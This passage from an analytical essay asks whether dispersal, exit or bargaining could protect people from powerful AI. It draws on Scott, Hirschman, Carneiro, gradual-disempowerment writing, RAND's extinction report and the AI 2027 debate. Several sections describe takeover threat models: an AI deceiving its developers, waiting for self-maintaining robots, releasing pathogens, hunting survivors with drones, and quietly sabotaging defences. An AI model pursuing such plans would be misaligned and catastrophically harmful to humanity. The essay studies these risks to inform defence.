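One step later the forecast is 0.21 and the true value is 0.8. An error that starts at ε and doubles at every step reaches size Δ after log₂(Δ/ε) steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely gives the forecaster only about ten more useful steps, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Mathematicians call this *sensitivity to initial conditions*. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in the early 1960s, when he restarted a computer weather model from rounded numbers and soon got completely different weather.

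Much of what people do is easier to predict than the weather. If a bookkeeper goes to the same office every weekday, you don't need precise measurements to predict where she will be on Tuesday morning. But large events can depend on small ones, such as whether a sentry falls asleep, so even a superintelligence probably could not predict where each family in a war zone will be a year from now.

People can also make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random. If a family draws lots to choose among ten equally good valleys, a pursuer has only a one in ten chance of guessing the right one. Like the one-time pad, this works however clever the pursuer is. But the family needs ten good valleys to choose from, and a pursuer can still easily predict basic needs such as water.

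A pursuer that can keep checking its target's position does not need to forecast far ahead. If the forecaster in the example measures the number again every five steps, with the same small error as before, the forecast is never wrong by more than 0.0032. A drone following a family has to predict their position only a few seconds ahead. The fleet in the earlier search example would search all ten valleys without predicting anyone's movements.

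Unpredictability is a bigger problem for a pursuer that cannot correct its mistakes. An AI planning to seize power might get only one attempt, and millions of people would react in ways it could not foresee. If the attempt failed, they might shut it down. That gives the AI a reason to wait, or not to try. Once it was securely in control, if a search failed, it would lose only the time needed to search again.

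### Does machine learning repeat the planners' mistake?

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott argued that ambitious planners fail because they have to simplify a society to see it, and then ignore whatever they have left out. He contrasted *techne*, knowledge that people can write down as exact rules, with *metis*, the practical knowledge that people gain from long experience of similar but rarely identical tasks, such as farming a particular piece of land. One of his examples is Tanzania, where officials moved farmers into planned villages and caused what he called "general ruin". Scott thought these plans were based less on science than on an idea of what a modern village should look like.

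Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, expects AI to fail in much the same way. AI companies claim their models can absorb even unspoken knowledge from data, but Horning thinks the models are too static and schematic to anticipate every situation. He predicts that people will develop new local knowledge to get by alongside the systems, including ways to confuse them. The political scientist Henry Farrell is less sure. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, he points out that a language model simplifies the text it learns from but is not a set of rules, so it is neither techne nor metis. He leaves open whether such models will ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

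Lermen and colleagues' language models identified far more forum users from their ordinary comments than the older method did from a fixed list of attributes. The officials Scott describes had to give people surnames and standard measures before they could keep track of them, but a pursuer with this software can work from whatever people have already written. Machine learning removes this weakness, so people can no longer rely on untidy records to protect them.

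A model can't learn from text what nobody has recorded, such as villagers' knowledge of which spring still runs in a dry year. But metis comes from practice, and machines can practise too. KataGo learned Go from millions of games rather than from written rules, so its skill resembles metis more than techne. Its trouble with ring-shaped groups of stones suggests that a system learns little about situations that rarely come up in practice. An AI that ran a farming district might do well in ordinary years and badly in the first severe drought, when old people who remembered the last one would know better, though it could presumably ask them or watch what they did.

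A system can also misclassify people and still harm them. Horning quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who describes an algorithm "judging and punishing people who don't fit the model". Someone the software misidentifies as a criminal is worse off than someone it classifies correctly, and Horning expects marginalized people to suffer most from such errors.

Scott's planners often failed to improve people's lives but succeeded in controlling them. Soviet collectivization was a disaster for farming, and millions of people starved, but Scott acknowledged that it let the state decide what farmers planted and take a large share of the grain. A ruler needs to know far less about a village to empty it than to make it prosper, little more than where it is. Planners' ignorance therefore protects people mainly from a pursuer that wants something it cannot get from them by force.

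### Refuge or delay

A weakness can protect people permanently only if the pursuer cannot learn to overcome it. No pursuer can learn to predict a truly random choice, but such a choice protects only one secret, such as which valley a family is in. A pursuer that can search every valley can find the family without predicting its choice.

Blind spots and missing local knowledge usually provide only a delay, because training and practice reduce both, but the delay can be long. KataGo was still vulnerable to rings in May 2024, seventeen months after its developers had begun working on the flaw, even though they knew exactly what was wrong. A delay of that length could save someone who is waiting for a government to fall, but it would be much less useful to someone hiding from an AI that could search for decades.

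## Does leaving give people bargaining power if their labour is not needed?

People who leave a ruler openly instead of hiding from him sometimes win better treatment for those who stay. *Exit, Voice, and the State*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1978), contrasts exit with *voice*, which means staying in an organization and complaining or protesting to try to improve it.

Easy exit can keep rulers weak. Nambikuara families in central Brazil left a chief who demanded too much or managed food badly, and joined another band. European merchants gained similar protection once they could hold their wealth in bills of exchange, written orders to pay money somewhere else. Montesquieu observed that a trader could send such wealth abroad without a trace, so kings gained little by seizing property at will and had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith added that land, by contrast, cannot be hidden or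 moved.

But a government may be glad to see people go. In the nineteenth century most European states let emigrants leave freely, partly because those leaving included socialists and other troublemakers. Hirschman suggests that their departure made it safer to give the vote to those who stayed. Governments worried about departures only when they needed the people who were leaving. Ireland lost about 15 people per thousand each year between 1956 and 1961, and adopted a national plan to attract industry and keep people at home. East Germany also lost many people in the 1950s, and built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving.

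### A farmer, a ruler and a machine

A small model shows when a threat to leave restrains a ruler. Suppose a farmer produces 100 sacks of grain a year in the valley. In the hills she could produce 60, but moving would cost her 10, so leaving is worth 50 to her. If the ruler takes *t* sacks, she stays as long as

100 − *t* ≥ 60 − 10,

so he can take at most 50. If he builds roads and sends patrols that cut her hill living to 20, leaving is worth only 10, and he can take 90. Her share depends on how well she could live elsewhere, not on how much she produces. If better seed doubled her valley harvest and the hills stayed open, the ruler could take 150 and still leave her 50.

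The patrols are worth up to 40 sacks a year per farmer to the ruler, which helps explain why open land has not always made people free. Hirschman cites an old argument that open land can encourage slavery, because landowners who want workers have to stop them from leaving to farm for themselves. The valley states of Southeast Asia needed manpower, so they had the same reason to chase runaways.

Now suppose the ruler buys a machine that can farm the same plot and produce 100 sacks at a running cost of *m*. The machine leaves him 100 − *m*, so he prefers the farmer only if he can take more than that from her. She leaves if he takes more than 50. So some rates of tax suit them both only when *m* is above 50.

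| Situation | Most the farmer will pay to stay | What the ruler loses if she goes |
|---|---|---|
| Open hills, no machine | 50 | 50 |
| Roads and patrols, no machine | 90 | 90 |
| Open hills, machine costs 60 to run | 50 | 10 |
| Open hills, machine costs 5 to run | 50 | Nothing (he gains 45) |

Once the ruler has the cheap machine, the farmer can't get a lower tax by threatening to leave, and he may evict her before she can go. But he also has no reason to send a patrol to bring her back, so escape is easier if she only wants to get away from him. He might still want the land she has fled to.

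In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) reach similar conditions using a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something worth 1 from her. She can leave (worth *E* to her), accept the loss (worth 0) or protest (at a cost of *c*). If the government ignores her protest, she then chooses whether to leave or stay. The government values her continued loyalty at *L*.

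The government's choice depends on what the citizen would do if it ignored her. She would leave only if *E* is greater than 0, and if she would stay, the government can safely ignore her. If she would leave, the government compares keeping what it took, worth 1, with giving it back and keeping her, worth *L*, and yields only if *L* is greater than 1. So protest works only when she has somewhere better to go and the government needs her. Patrols weaken the first condition by reducing *E*, and machines that replace her labour weaken the second by reducing *L*.

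East Germany had seemed stable for decades, and many observers thought its government did not depend on public support. Then in May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. People who had kept quiet began protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Wall. Clark and his co-authors conclude that the government had always needed its citizens but could ignore them while they could not leave.

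In the game, a protest imposes the same cost on the government whether or not it gives in, so the cost never affects its choice. A strike or uprising that continues until the government gives in could affect that choice, but the game leaves these out. People with nowhere to go may have the most reason to attempt one, and a ruler who no longer needs workers might still fear an uprising.

### Somewhere to go

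In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that states first arose where the losers of wars could not get away, a condition he called *circumscription*. In most of the Amazon basin, villages stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart, separated by forest that anyone could clear and farm. A defeated village could move and live about as well as before, so the victors could not make it pay tribute. On the coast of Peru, people farmed 78 short valleys shut in by mountains, desert and sea. Once they had filled the good land, they fought over it, and the losers had to submit and pay tribute. Villages grew into chiefdoms and then kingdoms, until the Incas ruled all of Peru.

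Carneiro added two cases because some chiefdoms had arisen in open country. Along the Amazon, the annual flood left such rich soil, and the river held so much food, that people who lost a war often chose to submit rather than move to the poorer forest behind them. Among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages in the middle of the territory found it harder to move away than those at the edge because other villages were in the way, which he called *social circumscription*. These additions make the theory fit more places but also make it harder to refute, and he admitted that his history of Peru was partly inference. Leaving works only if there is somewhere to go, whether or not he was right about the first states.

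Social circumscription now covers nearly the whole world, because states claim almost all habitable land and someone who leaves one government's territory usually enters another's. The bookkeeper who wants to avoid AI is in a position more like that of the farmers beside the Amazon. She could live in a cabin without a bank account, but she would lose her job, her doctor and most of her friends.

Changing banks may not help her either if every bank uses software from the same few suppliers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that an AI company can sell to customers anywhere without building a factory near them, so a handful of firms could supply the whole world. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that people may eventually have to go through AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as most people now need a lawyer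 to deal with a court.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Even someone with an excellent place to go has no leverage over a ruler who does not need her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make people unnecessary to their rulers without any AI system plotting to seize power, a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because neither can run without people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

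Governments also depend on people. They need workers to pay taxes, officials to apply the law, and soldiers and police to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's work to argue that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator has to avoid angering his troops or their families. Automated police and weapons would remove that limit, and better surveillance could let a government stop an uprising before it began. This would weaken the pressure on governments that Clark and his co-authors leave out of their game.

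Companies and countries can each have good reasons to use more AI, and together their choices make people less necessary, even if no one intends it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human soldiers and administrators may fall behind its rivals.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the result to the *resource curse*. A state funded by oil can neglect its citizens because it doesn't rely on their taxes, and such states often raise ordinary people's living standards less than more diverse economies do. The paper argues that states and companies that earn their money from AI would face similar incentives, with more at stake. An oil state still needs people to staff its offices and guard its wells, but a state with capable enough AI and robots might not.

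Carvalho is more worried about a small group of people who own the machines. A medieval lord lived off his peasants but needed them to grow his food, and he had a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith on his estate. Carvalho imagines a family today that owns a car factory, pays taxes on its sales and hires cooks and gardeners. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its house, it would no longer need customers or servants, and the government would have no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

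The power to strike might also pass from workers to AI companies. Carvalho suggests that companies controlling much of the world's artificial labour could withdraw it from a country, with the effect of a national strike. They could also move their profits to tax havens by charging their local branches for patents and software. Hirschman noticed in 1978 that wealthy people often moved their money abroad to block taxes and social reforms. In the model's terms, the AI company would have a good place to go and a government that needed it, while the worker might have neither.

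These arguments depend heavily on the analogy with oil and on the assumption that AI keeps improving until it can replace most people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. If progress halted for a long time, many workers would keep the leverage they have now. But AI has continued to improve quickly since these accounts appeared in early 2025, so the possibility of a halt is little comfort.

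### What people might still have to bargain with

Some human skills could stay scarce. If AI did nine-tenths of the work in building a house but still needed an electrician, the electrician could charge a great deal, because the rest of the work would be worth little without her. Kulveit and colleagues accept a version of this. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while machines take over the early tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. High pay for the last human jobs would therefore not show that people were safe, and it would give companies a strong reason to automate those jobs next.

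The supply of skilled people may shrink as well. Carvalho describes a student who hears that a program now beats 85 per cent of human competitors at coding, and decides not to learn to code. If many students do the same, the program will beat a larger share of the next generation without improving.

Votes do not depend on how much the voter produces. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States all earned large sums from natural resources and remained democracies. Clark and his co-authors explain that these countries already had strong democratic institutions when the money arrived. On this view, oil money mostly stops dictatorships from becoming democratic. The record of these four countries is the best evidence against the bleaker forecasts, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Norway's government still needed Norwegians to teach in its schools, serve in its army and pay taxes on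 their wages. Drago and Laine also want to strengthen democratic institutions, but they warn in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutions alone will not be stable if the people they protect have lost their economic importance.

Someone with enough shares in AI companies would have an income without a job. If she could also sell the shares and invest abroad, she would have the same kind of protection as Montesquieu's merchants. But most people own few shares, so someone would first have to give them more. The assets behind the shares are also harder to move than a bill of exchange. A data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, so a government can find and seize it about as easily as it can a field.

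A government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would protect people from the market by making them dependent on the state, which would no longer depend on them for taxes. Carvalho doubts that the rich would support such payments once they had no use for workers. European elites accepted welfare states and wider voting rights partly because they feared riots and strikes. He cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems were effective at quelling it. People therefore have more bargaining power if they demand shares or a guaranteed income now, while they still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike.

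Competition between states might not help people who have lost their value as workers. In the model, suppose a neighbouring ruler takes only 30 sacks. The farmer could keep 70 there, or 60 after the cost of moving, so her own ruler could take no more than 40 without giving her a reason to leave. But the neighbour makes this offer because he wants her grain. If he has machines too, he may close his border instead. States could still compete for residents who bring money or rare skills, but that would not help anyone else.

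Competition among AI companies is more promising for their customers. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap enough for small organizations, or even individuals, to run their own. No company could then threaten a country by cutting off its service, and the bookkeeper could leave a supplier she distrusted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this future seem more likely because it matched leading American models at lower cost. Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any person or company controls, and wants countries outside the United States to develop their own AI. But cheap AI would replace workers at least as quickly as expensive AI, so it would help people much more as customers than as employees.

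### Refusing AI today

Leaving AI systems today usually means withholding data, work or custom from the companies that build or use them, rather than moving house. One person's refusal barely affects a large company, so by itself it gives that person about as much leverage as the farmer whose labour a ruler can replace with a cheap machine.

In May 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began training AI on public posts by adults in the European Union. Users had a legal right to object, and Meta gave them a form to do it. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training and lost. Users who objected could keep their own posts out, but not everything their friends had posted about them, and their objections did not stop the training.

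Large collections of data may give their owners more bargaining power. Carvalho reports that developers have largely used up the public web, and that AI trained on text written by other AI gets worse. He expects private databases and undigitized archives to become more valuable. A newspaper or a hospital could therefore ask a high price for its records, or refuse to sell. This advantage may not last, because developers can collect new data from cameras and robots, and some systems, such as KataGo, need no human data.

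Authors have won money from an AI company by suing it rather than by withdrawing their work. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. That September the company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The ruling gave authors no way to keep a book out of training once a company had bought a copy.

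A strike by American video game performers lasted almost a year and ended in July 2025 with a contract that changed how companies may use AI. Companies must now get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of her. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which prevents companies from using the replicas to produce new material. The union won these terms while the companies still needed its members to make their games. The contract gives actors less protection against synthetic voices that do not copy any of them.

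## Could scattered populations survive an attack by AI?

Nobody could bargain with an AI whose goal was to kill every human, so survival would depend on whether it could reach them all. In September 2026 some AI researchers publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, looks for a way AI could cause human extinction. They wrote it at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization best known for its studies of nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because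 humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed", and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left some people alive did not count as extinction.

The team examined how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change. How well dispersal protects people varies greatly among the three.

### Explosions, disease and heat

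People are safest from weapons that do their damage in one place. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but Vermeer says people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

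Disease spreads from person to person, so a remote village is safe only if it has no visitors. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. The table extends his arithmetic, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors in the world | Survivors in a city of a million |
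|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1 |
| 99.99999% | 820 | Probably none |

If the 820,000 survived by luck or natural immunity, they would be scattered at random among the dead. A village of 500 would have about a 5 per cent chance of having any survivors. Most survivors would have to find other people before they could farm properly or raise children.

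A village that shut itself off in time would keep all 500 people, along with its tools, its seed and its midwife. The number of survivors is

*N*(1 − *rd*),

where *N* is the population, *r* is the share of people whom the disease reaches and *d* is the share of those people who die. When *d* is close to 1, nearly everyone who survives does so because the disease never reached them. The RAND team judged that somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. Extinction would then depend on communities that had isolated themselves, which the AI would have to infect or kill in some other way. The report leaves open whether an AI could do this. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes its conclusion on disease: "we cannot rule out the possibility".

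Dispersal gives no protection if the whole planet becomes too hot to live on. Vermeer does not think ordinary climate change could do this, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. An AI that secretly organized their production on a huge scale could leave nowhere habitable, without needing to find anybody. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it adds that AI's role is unclear. The main protection is that production on that scale would be hard to hide from international monitoring, so people might notice and try to stop it.

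An AI might also combine several methods, each of which could kill people who survived the others. A small population that survived the attack might still die out in the next drought or epidemic, because it would have few reserves and no outside help.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to kill everyone. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would have to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed and persuade people to help it. And it would have to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

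The first requirement is open to dispute. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe does not require hostility or intent to harm people. Their definition of catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment and the irreversible collapse of civilization, so the two claims are partly about different outcomes. An AI might still kill people as a side effect of its industrial activity, but that is a separate danger from a deliberate attack.

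The last requirement currently gives people a good deal of protection. AI systems run in data centres, which depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. If an AI killed most of humanity today, the machines it runs on would soon stop, and it could not keep searching for survivors in remote places. This protection disappears once robots can run the power stations and build more robots.

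### Going after the survivors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years with two endings, describes an AI that waits before it attacks. In the "race" ending, an American company ignores signs that its AI is working against it. The AI becomes a trusted adviser to the government, then makes a secret deal with its Chinese rival, and the two create a joint successor called Consensus-1. By the end of 2028, factories managed by AI are producing a million robots a month. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours. The few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines", are "mopped up by drones".

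By that point Consensus-1 has everything on the RAND list. It wants people gone, it runs the factories and the weapons, nearly everyone trusts it, and its robots can maintain themselves. AI 2027 noted in November 2025 that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for very advanced AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The order of events matters more here than the dates, because an AI that attacked before it had these robots would cut off its own electricity.

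The scenario gives only half a sentence to the deaths of the people whom the RAND team found hardest to kill. It does not explain, for example, how a drone would find a submerged submarine, and Sanchez thought that the best-hidden submarines would remain safe in the near term. But a submarine carries only about three months' food, after which its crew would have to go ashore, so an AI could watch the coasts instead of searching the oceans.

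Delay favours whichever side can supply itself for longer. A village that can hide for a year may outlast an AI that needs human engineers. An AI that can do without them can keep searching with better equipment, and even the modest fleet in the earlier search example would eventually find nearly everyone on open ground. The follow-up to the attack therefore matters much more than the attack itself. The RAND team and *AI 2027* both expect some people to survive the first weeks, and differ mainly in what they assume the AI could still do afterwards.

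The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom start by killing everybody. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, which the Observatory calculates as about one death per 10,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone, by any method. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

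The objection is good, although surrender did not put everyone in the Netherlands within the occupiers' reach. The Germans used the country's excellent population registers to find Jews, and killed about three-quarters of the 140,000 or so who lived there. More than 20,000 went into hiding, and most of those survived. They lived in attics and on farms, and people whom the Germans were not trying to kill gave them food and ration cards. If an AI were trying to kill everyone, there would be no such helpers, and each hidden group would have to come outside to feed itself.

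### What forecasters expected

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked separately about catastrophes, which kill many people, and extinction, which leaves almost nobody. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how often the forecasters expected survivors. They included experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction this century, from all causes together. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent.

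For AI alone, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, even if a few small groups survived.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests that extinction would follow in about a sixth to a quarter of AI catastrophes. This is only a rough guide, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Both groups apparently thought that most AI catastrophes would leave at least several thousand people alive. Some forecasters who thought extinction unlikely argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by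 going after them. The last argument does not apply to an AI whose goal is to kill everyone.

The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT. Most participants thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two systems did so in July of that year. Nobody has tested superforecasters over periods as long as eighty years. And because the tournament's questions were about deaths, its figures do not cover a future in which people survive but an AI controls them permanently.

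### If the defenders also have advanced AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the scenario in *AI 2027* is inconsistent. Scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, but the survivors face a superintelligence with little more than today's technology. He thinks people should have much better defences by then. Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted Buterin's essay and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

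Buterin's main example is disease. Epidemiologists use *R₀* for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if each case leads to more than one other and dies out if each leads to fewer. Buterin guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission through the air to a quarter. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected could cut it to a third of what remained, and strengthening people's immune systems could divide it by another 1.5. Together these would give

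*R* = *R₀* / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = *R₀* / 18.

Measles is one of the most infectious diseases known, with an *R₀* of about 15, but with lamps and filters in buildings, each case would lead to fewer than one other and the disease would die out. Sensors that could recognize unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a new disease to spread unnoticed. These numbers are guesses about technology that people would still have to install in millions of buildings. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in people's buildings.

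He thinks the likelihood of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a strong position and did not want to risk it, although he does not predict a clean victory for humans. A surviving country with an army and its own AI might deter it in this way, but scattered families could not.

Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must control their own security, so that one AI does not command every police force and army. The attacker must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking. It must also not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He is optimistic about preventing such hacking, because developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He wants people to counter persuasion with AI on their own devices that serves their interests and can warn them when another system is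 manipulating them.

Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that a friendly AI working with a technology company could put the defences in place fast enough. He also suspects that real events would be "a lot less... clean" than his scenario, perhaps a messy war instead of a sudden massacre. But he doubts that a friendly AI would exist. In his scenario, the leading companies have absorbed or ruined their competitors by 2028, and all the most capable systems are working towards goals that people did not choose. These systems could fund many impressive defensive projects while quietly neglecting the few that would stop them.

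The researcher Tom Davidson challenged Kokotajlo on this in the comments. He argued that a company's staff could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the staff would have reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo replied that the staff could not tell an AI that was working against them from one that was behaving reasonably but not quite as they would like. Some would conclude that it was hostile but fail to persuade enough of the others. Davidson also argued that an AI takeover would require years of building in the physical world, so defenders whose AI was six months behind could still keep up. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too long, because the stronger AI might find a plan that the weaker one had missed.

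They mostly disagree about how many independent and trustworthy AI systems there would be, rather than about filters or viruses. If there are several, Buterin's case is strong, and people in ordinary towns might survive without going anywhere. If there are none, isolated communities matter again, but his defences would only partly protect them, because a filter can keep out a virus but not a drone. Another commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI could keep a list of everyone who used such equipment, so buying protection against disease might make a household easier to find.

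Kokotajlo also distinguishes between preventing a quick massacre and winning the war that follows. France might keep its power grid running through a superhuman cyberattack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories.

### Bunkers, islands and submarines

Most purpose-built refuges date from the Cold War. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, and the United States built a secret bunker for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia. Engineers designed them to protect people from blast and radioactive fallout, and fallout weakens on its own. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. After two days, the radiation is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks, about a thousandth. People with enough food and water can stay inside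 until the radiation has fallen far enough for them to leave.

An AI searching for people hiding in bunkers would not weaken while they waited. A bunker also leaves traces in building permits, delivery records and the memories of the people who dug it. The bunker built for the US Congress stayed secret for about thirty years, until a newspaper reporter exposed it in 1992. Software that can read untidy records in bulk, like the language models Lermen and colleagues tested, would probably have found it much sooner.

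Islands protect people best against disease, and would offer less protection against a powerful AI. A government can keep a virus out by turning ships away, because the virus cannot cross the sea on its own. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and the islands had no deaths from the disease. Western Samoa, less than a hundred miles away, let an infected ship land its passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. Large southern islands such as New Zealand might also be able to feed themselves after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. An AI, however, could find every inhabited island on a map and send aircraft there.

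Of these refuges, only missile submarines were designed to evade a pursuer. But each carries roughly 150 people, and in many navies almost all of them are men, so one crew alone could not start a new population.

Having many refuges helps much more against a disaster than against a pursuer. Suppose that each of *n* refuges has a chance *q* of lasting, and that what happens to one does not affect the others. The chance that at least one lasts is

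1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a thousand refuges each have a one in a thousand chance of surviving, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 63 per cent. Independence is often a reasonable assumption for an earthquake or a failed harvest, but it is less reasonable for a pursuer, who learns from each refuge it finds. A sensor that exposes one bunker will probably expose all bunkers of the same type, and a list of members found in one refuge may lead to the next. In the worst case, all thousand share the same weakness, and the chance that any survives falls back towards one in a thousand. Refuges of very different kinds, whose occupants know nothing about the other refuges, would do better.

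### How few people could recover

Vermeer gives "a few thousand people" as the minimum for a recovery, without deriving the figure. Genetics alone might allow fewer. If a population has *N* parents in each generation who pair at random, the share of its genetic diversity that remains after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t*.

A population with ten parents in each generation would keep 60 per cent of its original genetic diversity after ten generations, or about 250 years. One with fifty would keep 90 per cent, and one with 5,000 would keep 99.9 per cent. Low diversity makes inherited disease more common, but it does not doom a population that starts to grow quickly. The greater danger to a very small group is bad luck. One epidemic or shipwreck could kill all its young adults, and a group of thirty is unlikely to include both a doctor and somebody who can smelt iron.

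The mutineers of the British naval ship *Bounty* tried both to hide and to found a population. In 1790 nine of them settled on Pitcairn, a tiny island in the South Pacific, with six Polynesian men, about a dozen women and a baby. The navy sent a ship that captured the men who had stayed on Tahiti and then searched other islands for months. It never reached Pitcairn, which the charts showed well over a hundred miles from its true position. When an American sealing ship came across the settlement in 1808, only one mutineer was still there. Most of the men had died violently, largely at one another's hands. But there were many children, and by 1856 the population had grown to more than 190.

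Fewer than thirty people were therefore enough to start a growing population on a fertile island with a mild climate. They escaped the navy because of a mistake on a map, which satellite mapping would avoid. Pitcairn also doesn't show whether such a group could rebuild an industrial civilization, since the islanders soon had visiting ships to trade with.

Hiding from an AI would make recovery harder than it was on Pitcairn. Five thousand people in one valley could marry, trade and teach each other's children, but one search would find them all. Splitting into 170 groups of thirty would make them harder to find, but each group would soon run out of partners who were not close relatives. Young people would then have to travel between camps, and anyone who followed them would learn where the camps were. A growing population would also clear more land and light more fires, making it easier to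 find. Unlike survivors of a plague, these survivors might therefore have to keep their numbers low for as long as the AI kept looking.

### Mars

Elon Musk wanted to send people to Mars partly so that they would survive if civilization on Earth did not. He explained this in 2012 to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to TIME (2023), the dangers Musk had in mind were a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization, and Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list.

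The better-known version of Hassabis's reply comes from The New York Times. As Gizmodo quotes it, he warned that Mars would be a refuge only if superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and wipe them out there too. Business Insider reports the same account. TIME is the firmer source for the conversation itself, but the remark about machines following people relies on The New York Times's retelling.

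Whatever his exact words, the point is sound. Mars is a good refuge from an asteroid because an asteroid hits one planet, but an AI could send machines to Mars more easily than people could travel there, since machines need no air, food or water. It might not even have to send a machine, because computers would control the colony's air and heating, and a radio signal from Earth reaches Mars in three to twenty-two minutes. The colonists could refuse all software from Earth, but they would probably still need spare parts from there for a long time.

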